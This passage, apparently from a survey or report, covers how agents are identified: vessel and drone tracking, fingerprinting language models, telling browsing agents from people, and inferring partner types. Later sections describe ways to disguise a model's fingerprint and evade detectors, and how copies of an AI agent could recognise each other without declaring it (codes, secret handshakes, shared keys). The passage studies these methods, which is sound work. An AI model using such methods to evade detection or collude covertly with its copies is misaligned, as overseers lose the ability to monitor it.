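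*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) compared ships' GPS positions with satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 and found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels, and 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity, were missing from public tracking systems. The images covered only about 15% of the ocean's surface, but more than 75% of industrial activity at sea takes place there, according to a news report republished by ICSF, which supports fishing communities.

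Because of the missing ships, public tracking data also misrepresent where fishing takes place. They suggest similar amounts in Asia and Europe. In the satellite images, seven of every ten fishing vessels were in Asia and only one was in Europe, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space*.

Radar can show that a large object was at a particular place and time, even at night or through cloud. It can miss small boats, and it doesn't reveal a ship's name, owner or reason for silence. Even the type of ship is inferred. According to Global Fishing Watch, Paolo's team there trained models to identify which of the silent ships were probably fishing vessels.

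An untracked vessel may also be operating legally. Many fishing vessels have no duty to carry AIS, and some report to their government through a system that the public can't see. About three quarters of industrial fishing vessels are untracked, so the lack of a signal is weak evidence that any one of them is breaking the law.

The percentages cover missing broadcasts, not false ones. If a ship reports a false position, radar may show a ship where there is no broadcast and empty water at the reported position. Each mismatch is suspicious, but radar alone can't show that the same ship caused both.

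### Drone Remote ID

Most drones have less choice than these ships. The United States and the European Union both require drones to broadcast Remote ID, which phones and other receivers nearby can pick up over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. In the United States, the message contains the following, according to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026):

- a serial number, or a session ID in its place;
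- the position and altitude of the drone and of its control station;
- the drone's velocity and emergency status;
- the time of the position measurement.

The list does not include the operator's name. According to Rupprecht Law, an American law firm, a drone that weighs 0.55 lb (about 250 g) or less is exempt unless it flies under rules that require registration, such as those for commercial flights. The drone must broadcast from takeoff to shutdown. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the person at the controls must land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops. A drone without built-in equipment can carry an add-on module, but it then broadcasts the module's serial number.

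The required elements don't include a signature, and anyone can broadcast a false position with free software and cheap hardware. *TBRD* (2025) proposes authenticating messages with a short code that the drone computes using a secret key. The drone sends the code with the message and reveals the key a little later, when it is too old to use for a forgery. A receiver that already has the message can then use the key to check the code. This method cut authentication time per message from 1.2 seconds with a digital signature to 10 milliseconds.

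A drone that authenticates with a valid key can still report a false position, as Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*. They propose comparing the reported position with the signal's strength at several receivers, since nearby receivers should get a stronger signal than distant ones. The message doesn't include the transmitter's power, so the verifier has to estimate both that power and how quickly the signal fades with distance.

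These unknowns make some very large lies about position hard to detect. If a drone claims to be 50 km away, the claimed position is almost equally far from every receiver, and the verifier can fit much of the observed pattern by adjusting its two estimates. Dickerson and colleagues prove that, under their model, moving the false position further away in the same direction eventually stops making it easier to detect. More messages or better-placed receivers can help, and so would including the transmitter's power level in the broadcast.

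### What the dock robot still doesn't know

The dock robot can use a camera and a radio receiver to detect a robot outside, locate it, confirm that the two robots are separate, and match unit 14's message to one of them. But separate robots can have the same operator. If Harbour Linen sent ten robots, each would have its own body and direction profile, and the dock robot would need their credentials or other records to learn that one company ran them all.

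Sensing also reveals little about a robot's software or purpose. Kaminsky and colleagues cite security testers who gained full control of several commercial robots made by Unitree. If an attacker took control of unit 14 this way, its body and radio would not change, and its signature would still be valid if the key was stored on the robot. The dock robot could correctly identify unit 14 and let it in while it was following the attacker's instructions.

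## Can an agent tell what it is dealing with from output and timing?

The hotel can examine a selling agent's answers and how long each takes to arrive, even if the agent exists only as software and has no body or radio signal to measure. Researchers have used such traces to work out which model is producing the answers and, separately, to tell an AI from a person.

Knowing which model the other agent runs on is more useful to the hotel, for example to check a claim that Harbour Linen's agent runs on a model that is hard to hijack. Telling AIs from people matters more to a website that admits people and restricts agents.

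### How LLMmap identifies a model

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that asking an agent which model it runs on is an unreliable way to identify it. Only a few of the models they tested correctly gave their own name or origin, and some gave another model's name, such as openchat_3.5, which claimed to be ChatGPT. Such mistakes usually arise because developers train a model on another model's output. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation.

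A wrong answer can still help if a model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while its larger relative Phi-3-medium correctly answers "Phi", so the question distinguishes them. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt. Several kinds worked well:

- questions about the model itself, such as who created it;
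- harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently;
- questions on controversial subjects, such as whether climate change is real;
- malformed text, such as a greeting that switches between languages.

They started with about 50 questions and searched for a combination that worked well together, which left eight. LLMmap then identifies a model as follows:

1. It sends the eight questions to the unknown agent and collects the answers.
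2. A ready-made language tool turns each question and each answer into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A small neural network combines all of these into one vector of 384 numbers, the signature. Its training taught it to give a model similar signatures under different system prompts, and to give different models different ones.
4. LLMmap compares the signature with a database of known models and picks the closest. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

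To add a new model to the database, someone only has to ask it the eight questions and store its signature, without training the network any further.

A second version of LLMmap chooses from a fixed list of 42 models instead of using a database. Under system prompts that were not in its training data, it identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. The database version was right 91% of the time for models included in its training and 81% for models the researchers added afterwards.

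If the database doesn't contain the model, the closest match will be wrong. LLMmap therefore also checks whether a signature is too far from all the known ones, and this check was right about 82% of the time.

### When the system prompt or the model changes

Those results come from simulated applications running models from 2024 or earlier. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested 27 models under 18 system prompts, and the earlier method it used for comparison identified the right model only about 48% of the time. Fixed questions can fail when a medical assistant refuses a question about code, or when a safety filter blocks a harmful request before it reaches the model. A long system prompt can also influence the answer more than a short question does.

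AdaptPrint starts with questions that suit the service. It might ask a towel seller how a hotel with a pool should weigh softness against drying time. It then gives each candidate model the same question, has it continue the seller's answer, and asks it a follow-up question. The candidate whose replies most resemble the seller's is the best match. AdaptPrint picked the right model 80.6% of the time and ranked it in the top five 92.1% of the time. This method requires access to every candidate model, which is more work than storing signatures.

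Developers also make new models by training existing ones further, and a selling agent may well run on one of these. They are harder to trace. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that LLMmap's first choice of parent model was right for five of 22 such models, and that the parent was among its top three choices for 11. Pasquini and colleagues had built LLMmap for a different task, recognising particular model versions.

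*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to each question and compares how the two models' answers change. It reports that this works better than earlier methods that need no training. As *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes, all such methods are limited because a model's output varies randomly, which makes it less reliable evidence than the model's internal numbers. The hotel will almost never have access to those numbers.

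### Recognising a model by its clicks

A website can collect evidence about an agent without asking it anything, by recording its clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into browser actions. A script on each page recorded what the agent did and when, and a classifier learned to recognise each model from 41 features, such as the typical pause before a click.

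The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The averages are lower and depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if the classifier finds most of a model's visits and is usually right when it names that model.

| What changed between training and test | Average F1 score | Score from guessing |
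|---|---|---|
| Neither the kind of task, the website nor the harness | 73–79% | 7% |
| The kind of task, on the same website | 41–56% | 7% |
| The website | 26–30% | 7% |
| The harness (six models) | 10–21% | 17% |
| Nothing, after training on both harnesses (six models) | 74–81% | 17% |

So a classifier trained on only one harness is useless on another, but a website can recognise models in either if it trains on examples from both. The website also needs a fairly long visit, as the average score was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

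Models left out of a classifier's training remain hard to detect as new. When Lugoloobi and colleagues left out Seed-2.0-Lite, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as new on three of the four sets of tasks, although Seed-2.0-Lite was the model it recognised best when included in training.

### Telling a browsing agent from a person

Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the website already knew its visitor was an agent. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested whether it could find out. They built a website on which seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, and found several differences:

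- The students moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked.
- The students typed more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Some agents pasted whole texts or filled in a field without pressing any keys.
- The agents scrolled in jumps rather than smoothly.

A classifier that used only behaviour distinguished the agents from the students and from one another with an F1 score of 99.9%. But it had been trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. On a task that was not in its training data, its score fell to between 63% and 80%. In some of those errors, it may have confused one agent with another rather than with a person.

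Adding browser details, such as screen size and fonts, raised the score on unseen tasks to between 93% and 97%. That improvement may not carry over to real websites, because most of the agents that ran locally showed the details of the researchers' computers, while the students used their own.

Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free bot protection, which many websites use. It fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus probably identifies itself, since Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot.

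*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also reports that keyboard and mouse behaviour can tell six agents apart, even when their network traffic looks similar. It describes Skyvern's mouse use as human-like, whereas Wang and colleagues saw no continuous mouse movement from Skyvern or any other agent they tested. The two studies may have tested different versions of Skyvern. If so, an update could remove the clearest sign in the list above.

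### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Its agents attracted worldwide attention by discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion. But people could tell their agents what to post, and for a time a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate the accounts that acted on their own from those that people steered.

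The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at set intervals, which were at least four hours on Moltbook. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while a person would step in at any time. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

Suppose one account posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another after gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 7.2 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 0.2 and the second about 1.2. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

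The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over 14 days. For this measure, Li used only the posts and required at least five per account, which excluded 82% of accounts. Li classified 15.3% of the remaining 9,838 as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

Li had to check the classification indirectly because nobody knew which accounts people steered. Promotional language and the owners' Twitter profiles showed no association with timing, so Li relied mainly on an outage. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security flaw came to light, and when it reopened on 3 February, every agent needed its owner's help to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts.

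This is weak support. Every agent needed a person to log it in, so an early return may show only that an account had an attentive owner. The paper also contradicts itself. In another passage, the regular accounts return before the human operators, and the paper treats that as support too. It also puts the outage at 44 hours, but the start and end times it gives are about 68 hours apart.

Programs can also produce irregular timing. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active accounts on Moltbook and found that 99 had irregular timing, but that their typical gaps of under four minutes pointed to automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) found that one account, eudaemon_0, posted 6,224 comments in 11 days, with 48% of the gaps between them shorter than five seconds. Some of its comments of more than 500 characters arrived within milliseconds of each other, faster than anyone could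 type them. Moltbook still briefly suspended the account for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI.

Regular posting is therefore fairly good evidence that a program sets the schedule, but irregular posting does little to show whether a person is involved. A person may also have written the instructions for an account that posts at regular times.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test can mislead if what it looks for is rare. Suppose the hotel tests 10,000 selling agents to find impostors, meaning those that run on a different model from the one they declare. The test catches 95% of impostors and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents, and 2% of the agents are impostors. The hotel can then expect:

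- 200 impostors, of which the test flags 190;
- 9,800 honest agents, of which the test flags 490.

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are right, or about 28%. An agent that passes is very likely to be honest, because only 10 of the 9,320 that pass are impostors. If half of the agents were impostors, 95% of the same test's alarms would be right.

A second test with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Among the agents already flagged, it would flag about 180 of the 190 impostors but only about 25 of the 490 honest agents, so 88% of the agents flagged twice would be impostors. Asking the same eight questions again would not achieve this, because an unusual system prompt that made an honest agent look like an impostor the first time would probably do so again.

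The near-perfect scores for browsing agents have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues recorded about 13 agent sessions for every human one, but people far outnumber agents on many websites. They held back a fifth of the data for testing, which would be about 110 human sessions. A classifier could make no mistakes on 110 sessions and still wrongly flag nearly 3% of human sessions in the long run. At that rate, if 2% of a website's visitors were agents and the classifier caught them all, more than half of its alarms would be wrong.

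### Disguising a fingerprint

Honest operators also have a reason to hide their model, because an attacker who knows it can choose tricks that work on it. Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that replaces answers in which the model names itself or refuses a request. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and worked best when the replacements came from another, randomly chosen model. But the researchers regained similar accuracy with other kinds of questions. Blocking the exact wording of known questions is weaker still, since the questioner can paraphrase them.

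An operator could instead have a second model paraphrase each answer before sending it. The hotel would then see the second model's wording and might identify that model instead. The content of an answer can survive rewriting, so a refusal would probably still look like a refusal.

How well a disguise works depends on what the operator knows about the test. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes attempts to retrain models to evade a method called LLMPrint. Evasion could succeed completely when the operator knew all the test questions, but nearly all the models remained detectable when the operator had only a general idea of the method. A hotel that uses such a test should therefore keep the questions secret. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that most earlier studies tested only ordinary changes, such as further training, and not a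 host trying to hide its model.

Random delays hide timing, which was the most useful evidence in the browsing tests. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added delays between actions, the classifier's score dropped sharply. Retraining the classifier on delayed visits largely restored its score, because it learned to rely more on where agents clicked and which keys they pressed. Telling the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure also lowered the score, from 92% to 44% on one set of shopping tasks, and retraining raised it to 96%. But to retrain, a website needs examples from agents that use the same delays or procedure.

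Agents that imitate people could be harder to counter. Wang and colleagues expect browsing agents to become more human-like, which would weaken the signs they found. A person on Moltbook could also pass for an autonomous agent by scheduling posts every four hours.

### The same model, a different operator

Suppose the hotel correctly infers that the silent towel seller runs on GPT-5.4. Many operators can use that model, so the hotel still doesn't know who would owe it the towels or whether that party agreed to the sale. It also can't rely on the fingerprint to recognise the seller next month, because the operator may have switched models by then.

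Timing can sometimes suggest that several accounts share an operator. Four accounts on Moltbook wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li concluded that one person controlled all four. But Li acknowledged that there could be several operators, because the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Even if one person controlled all four, the 12-second gap doesn't identify that person.

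## How can an agent work with partners it cannot identify?

The robot at the hotel's loading dock may never learn who operates a delivery robot coming towards it in a narrow corridor. To get past, it only has to predict which side the other robot will take. The operator's name might not help, since two robots from the same company can run different software and keep to different sides.

In many joint tasks, an agent needs to know how its partner acts more than who its partner is. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, used the term ad hoc teamwork for cooperating with unknown teammates without agreeing on rules beforehand. They compare it to strangers with no common language who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing which of them has a phone or first-aid training.

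Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two such agents. The tester takes a team that can do the task, removes one member at random, and records how well the team does with each agent as the replacement. The tester repeats this many times with different teams and tasks, and the agent with the higher total is the better partner. They suggest that one way to build a good partner is to give it a strategy for each class of teammate and a method for recognising which class it has met.

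### Inferring how a partner acts

Type-based inference is one such method. A type is a complete rule for how a partner might act, with a probability for each action after any history. It differs from a model fingerprint because agents on different models have the same type if they act alike. The method works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a list of possible types. An expert can write the list, or software can derive it from records of earlier partners.
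2. It gives each type a starting probability, called the prior.
3. After each action it observes, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability that this type would have acted that way. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It chooses the best reply, which is the action with the best expected result given its current belief about the types.

In symbols, where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the partner's actions:

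P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × P(*a*₁ | type) × P(*a*₂ | type) × …

Suppose the dock robot keeps meeting the same delivery robot in the corridor. The delivery robot is either type A, which keeps left with probability 0.9, or type B, which keeps left with probability 0.3, and both types are equally likely at first. If both robots keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass without delay. Otherwise they block each other and lose 10 seconds. The dock robot can also pull over and wait, which always delays it by 3.5 seconds but still lets it see which side the other robot takes.

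| Moves seen so far | Belief in type A | Chance that the next move is left | Expected delay from keeping left | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 4.0 s | Wait |
| Left | 75% | 75% | 2.5 s | Keep left |
| Left, left | 90% | 84% | 1.6 s | Keep left |
| Left, left, left | 96% | 88% | 1.2 s | Keep left |
| Left, left, right | 56% | 64% | 3.6 s | Wait |

After three moves to the left, type A has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645 and type B has 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.0135, so the belief in A is 0.3645 / 0.378, or 96%. If the third move is to the right instead, the weights are 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0405 and 0.5 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.0315, and the belief in A is only 56%. One move to the right lowers the belief this much because type B is seven times as likely as type A to make it.

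The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that a few observations of a partner are often enough to find a match if the agent's list of possible types includes the partner's true type or one much like it.

### Where the inference fails

**The partner may not be on the list.** Suppose the delivery robot alternates between left and right. After 20 moves, the dock robot is more than 99.9% sure it has met type B, so it keeps right. It then gets blocked half the time and loses 5 seconds on average, which is worse than always waiting.

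The agent can't detect this mistake from its belief, which only compares the types on the list with one another. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) therefore describes a test the agent can run during the interaction to check whether its favoured type fits what it has seen. In 20 moves, a type B robot has only about a 5% chance of going left ten or more times, and it would almost never alternate perfectly. The test can combine several such statistics. If type B fails the test, the dock robot can go back to waiting.

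**The partner may change.** After ten lefts in a row, the odds in favour of type A are 59,049 to 1. If the operator then installs software of type B, the dock robot will need to see six rights in a row before it thinks B more likely. If its calculation allows for a 1% chance of a switch between any two moves, three rights in a row are enough, but the robot never becomes quite as sure of a partner that doesn't change.

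**A partner may pretend to be a different type to exploit the agent.** According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), work on ad hoc teamwork normally assumes that teammates behave collaboratively. A dishonest towel seller might deliver small orders as reliably as an honest seller until the hotel pays in advance for a large order. Because both types are equally likely to make each small delivery, a hotel that starts with a 10% belief that the seller is dishonest will still have that belief after 100 small deliveries.

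Small orders can protect the hotel where more observation doesn't, because they limit what the seller gains by cheating. If the hotel prepays for $200 of towels at a time and the seller makes $40 profit on each order, the future orders are worth $360 to the seller, using the same discount factor of 0.9 as in the entry-fee example. Keeping the money for one order without delivering brings in only an extra $160, so the seller does better by delivering. On a single prepaid order of $2,000, it would do better by cheating. This protection fails if the seller can return under a new name.

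**Learning has a cost.** Some types look the same until the agent does something risky. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose there is always a 70% chance of another round. A partner that has cooperated so far may be one that always cooperates, or a "grim" one that will defect for ever after the agent's first defection. Only a defection can tell them apart:

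- If both players cooperate throughout, the agent can expect 3 / 0.3 = 10.
- If it always defects against a partner that always cooperates, it can expect 5 / 0.3 = 16.7.
- If it always defects against a grim partner, it can expect 5 + 0.7 × 1 / 0.3 = 7.3.

The agent gains 6.7 by defecting if the partner always cooperates and loses 2.7 if the partner is grim. An agent that cares only about its own score should therefore try defecting if it thinks the chance that the partner always cooperates is above about 29%. In a single encounter, the agent has no later rounds in which to use what it learns.

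### Language models and hidden strategies

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 30-round games of this kind against five fixed strategies. The model was given the results of the last ten rounds but not the name of the strategy. After it reasoned about each round, the researchers measured which strategy it inferred it was facing and how likely it was to choose the best action.

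| Partner's strategy | Strategy identified correctly | Average probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 26% | 87% |
| Grim | 21% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 51% | 35% |

Guessing would identify the partner's strategy 20% of the time, and the model did little better against the random partner. It still usually chose well, because it tended to defect when unsure and defecting is the best reply to a random partner. Its high score against the grim partner probably has a similar explanation, since defecting becomes the best reply once that partner has started to defect.

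The copying partner was harder because the best reply is to cooperate. As defections by both players accumulated, the model increasingly mistook this partner for one that always defects. Reasoning lowered the probability of the best action from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model's final answer about this partner was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in the round. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one moderately sized model, and ten rounds of history are sometimes too few to distinguish the strategies.

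Even a correct belief about a partner helps only if the agent acts on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a cooking game based on Overcooked, in which two agents prepare dishes together. The study used 12 unfamiliar partners, each with its own preferences, such as washing plates or chopping. In the study's agent, a language model makes the plans and a type-based calculation estimates what the partner is currently doing. The agent interrupts its plan when the partner does something unlikely under its current belief.

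Goel and colleagues compared the new agent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that does not revise its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's current task about equally often (79% and 78%). But even when ProAgent identified the task correctly, it chose or continued an unsuitable task of its own 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. With GPT-4o as the planner, the new agent's average score in this kitchen was more than twice ProAgent's with two of the three groups of partners (1,533 against 732, and 1,420 against 549), but lower with the third (337 against 388).

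*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a negotiation test that separates errors of belief from errors of action. An agent negotiates with the same simulated counterpart under three conditions: it infers the counterpart's price limit, urgency and stance by itself, it receives the correct probabilities for them, or it learns their true values. The gain from receiving the correct probabilities measures how much poor inference hurt the agent's results. If the agent knows the true values and still falls short of the best achievable result, it is using them poorly.

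### Training with many partners and agreeing on conventions

Developers can avoid the list of types by training an agent with many different partners. A corridor robot that practises only with copies of itself may learn to always keep right, because the copies do the same. It would then block every robot that keeps left. If it practises with both kinds, it may learn to slow down and see which side the other robot takes.

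Policies trained in advance to cooperate with unfamiliar partners can work better than explicit inference. Goel and colleagues also tested two such policies, GAMMA and TALENTS, and at least one of them scored higher than the new language-model agent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. However, these policies need training for each environment. The language-model agent avoids that training but relies on a hand-written list of kitchen tasks.

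Partners that can talk can also agree on conventions as they go. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents incomplete maps of the same maze, with different squares hidden on each. The agents had to agree on every move, but the researchers gave them no format for describing positions. Most of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than when one agent had both maps, so running on the same model did not ensure that two agents understood each other. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row.

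The opening message made a large difference. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. In one example opening message, o3 defined the coordinates, gave its starting position and asked for the missing information. Results also improved when o3 wrote only the first message and a copy of GPT-4.1-mini then took over. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may need less help, but a clear first message is an easy precaution with any unknown partner.

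### What an identity label adds

A truthful label can save an agent the first few rounds of learning. If the dock robot can tell who operates the delivery robot and knows that 95% of that operator's robots are type A, it can keep left at the first meeting, with an expected delay of 1.3 seconds, instead of waiting 3.5 seconds. After the delivery robot has gone left three times, the label would reduce the expected delay by only about 0.2 seconds, because the robot's behaviour has already revealed most of what the label would.

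A label that gives no useful information about the task can do harm. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, grouped 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they had to agree on which members to remove, one at a time. Neither game rewarded an agent for siding with its own model family.

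In some groups, each agent saw the true model family of every member, while in others agents saw no family information. The groups with true labels succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 96% for those without labels, and used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that a model produces). Agents tended to agree with those that shared their label. They did so even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, so similar writing style was not the main reason.

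The harm extended to a task with right answers. On difficult science questions, groups with true labels were right about 10% less often than groups without labels. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the model family from the agents while the orchestrator keeps it for assigning work and tracing faults. They did not test labels that describe what an agent can do, which might help a group divide its work.

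Studies of people playing with AI partners differ on whether labeling the partner affects cooperation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (2026), an AI label made no detectable difference to how much people contributed to a shared pot. *When Trust Collides* (2025) reports that a partner's declared identity did affect how often people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Communication had a clearer effect in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), where one exchange of messages before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised people's cooperation with an AI from 49% to 84%.

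## Can copies of the same agent recognise each other without declaring it?

An agent that recognises its partner as a copy of itself knows how that partner makes decisions. In 2004, programs from the University of Southampton recognised each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament using only their moves.

### The Southampton programs

The tournament recreated a contest that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. Every program played about 200 rounds against every other program. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 5 and the other player 0. The organisers changed Axelrod's rules to let researchers enter several programs, and they added a league with noise, in which a program's move sometimes came out as its opposite.

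Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how their Southampton programs worked. Each team had one leader and many ordinary members:

1. Every program opened with a fixed series of moves, its code, whatever the opponent did. The leader had a different code from the members.
2. It compared the opponent's opening moves with both codes.
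3. Two members that recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the game.
4. A member that recognised the leader kept cooperating while the leader kept defecting, so the leader scored 5 a round and the member scored 0.
5. A member that recognised neither code kept defecting, which held down the outsider's score.

Over 200 rounds, a leader could collect almost 1,000 points from each member. Two outsiders that cooperated throughout would get 600 each.

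Rogers and colleagues entered 112 programs, in four teams of 28, with a code of seven moves. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival programs, also count 112 Southampton programs among the 223 entries. Grossman's Wired report, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), gives 60 programs and a code of five to ten moves, but Rogers and colleagues' own account is probably more reliable.

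Southampton's programs took the top three places in the league without noise. The winner scored 117,057, which was 16% more than the 100,611 scored by the best program from outside the team. Rogers and colleagues put their own lead at 13%, probably because they were describing the noisy league. According to Grossman, many of the programs that sacrificed their own scores finished at the bottom.

A much smaller team could have won. In the Southampton group's simulations with noise, a leader and two members played against 18 programs from outside the team, and one of the three won 86% of the tournaments. Against outsiders, the leader used tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Without a team, tit-for-tat came sixth among the same 18 programs.

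### What a code costs

A code of ten moves, each either cooperate or defect, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms. An opponent that moves at random therefore matches it once in 1,024 games. A seven-move code would produce a false match once in 128 games.

Real opponents are less random, and many cooperate until the other player defects. A code made up only of cooperation would match all of these players. As *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) points out, a code therefore needs at least one defection, and each defection has a drawback.

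Suppose a ten-move code contains five defections. Two copies that play it against each other each score 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20 in those rounds instead of 30. Over 200 rounds, each gets 590 points instead of 600, a loss of less than 2%. The loss can be far larger against an outsider. Against a grim program, which defects in every round after its opponent's first defection, an agent that could have scored 600 by cooperating ends up with about 200.

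Noise makes recognition harder. If each move has a 10% chance of coming out wrong, two ten-move codes both arrive intact only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The Southampton programs used an error-correcting code, which uses extra moves so that the receiver can recover a short message despite a mistake. Their code turned a four-move message into seven moves and could correct one error. The team calculated that two teammates would recognise each other 72% of the time. But the team used two of the 16 possible four-move messages, so a random outsider would pass for a teammate one time in eight.

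In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Rogers and colleagues switched to a 15-move code that could correct three errors, which raised the calculated recognition rate to 89% and cut false matches to one in 16. Their leader won the noisy league again, by 5%.

### The secret handshake

The Southampton code was new to its opponents, but a code that has been in use for longer attracts imitators. The economist Arthur Robson showed this in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) with what he called the secret handshake. He studied populations in which strategies that score well become more common.

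Suppose that agents meet in random pairs for a single round, with the same payoffs as in the tournament. At first everyone defects and scores 1. The population can then go through a cycle:

1. A few newcomers give a signal that nobody else uses. They cooperate with anyone who gives it and defect against the rest. If they make up 10% of the population, they average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The others still score 1, so the newcomers spread.
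2. When nearly everyone gives the signal, an imitator gives it too and then defects. With 1% imitators, an imitator averages 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96, while an honest signaller averages 2.97. The imitators take over, and everyone is back to scoring about 1.
3. If the signal costs a little to give, defectors that stay silent now do slightly better than the imitators. Once they have replaced them, a new group of cooperators can use the signal again.

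Robson, who studied a signal that does not lower the sender's payoff, concluded that a population can reach the better outcome in a single-round dilemma only temporarily. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya studied a signal that does lower the sender's payoff. In the version published in 2001, they found that cooperation still occurs some of the time, even when new strategies appear very rarely.

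To enter, the newcomers also need a signal that the existing population either does not see or gains nothing from seeing, according to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020). They have none left if the population already uses every available signal.

In repeated games, honest signallers can protect themselves by watching what happens after the handshake. Once a Southampton member recognised another member, it checked that the other kept cooperating, with some allowance for noise, and defected if it didn't. An imitator could therefore exploit it for only a few rounds. This check couldn't expose a program that copied the leader's code, because members expected their leader to defect. Rogers and colleagues considered such copying very unlikely because any two programs met only once.

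If copies of an AI agent used the same code in thousands of deals, imitators would have many chances to record it. The copies could instead share a secret key and use it to sign a new number for each other each time they meet, which would make a recording useless. But anyone who stole the key from one copy could pass for any of them.

### Reading the other agent's program

Imitation fails if each agent can inspect the other's decision rule. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. A player might submit this rule: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

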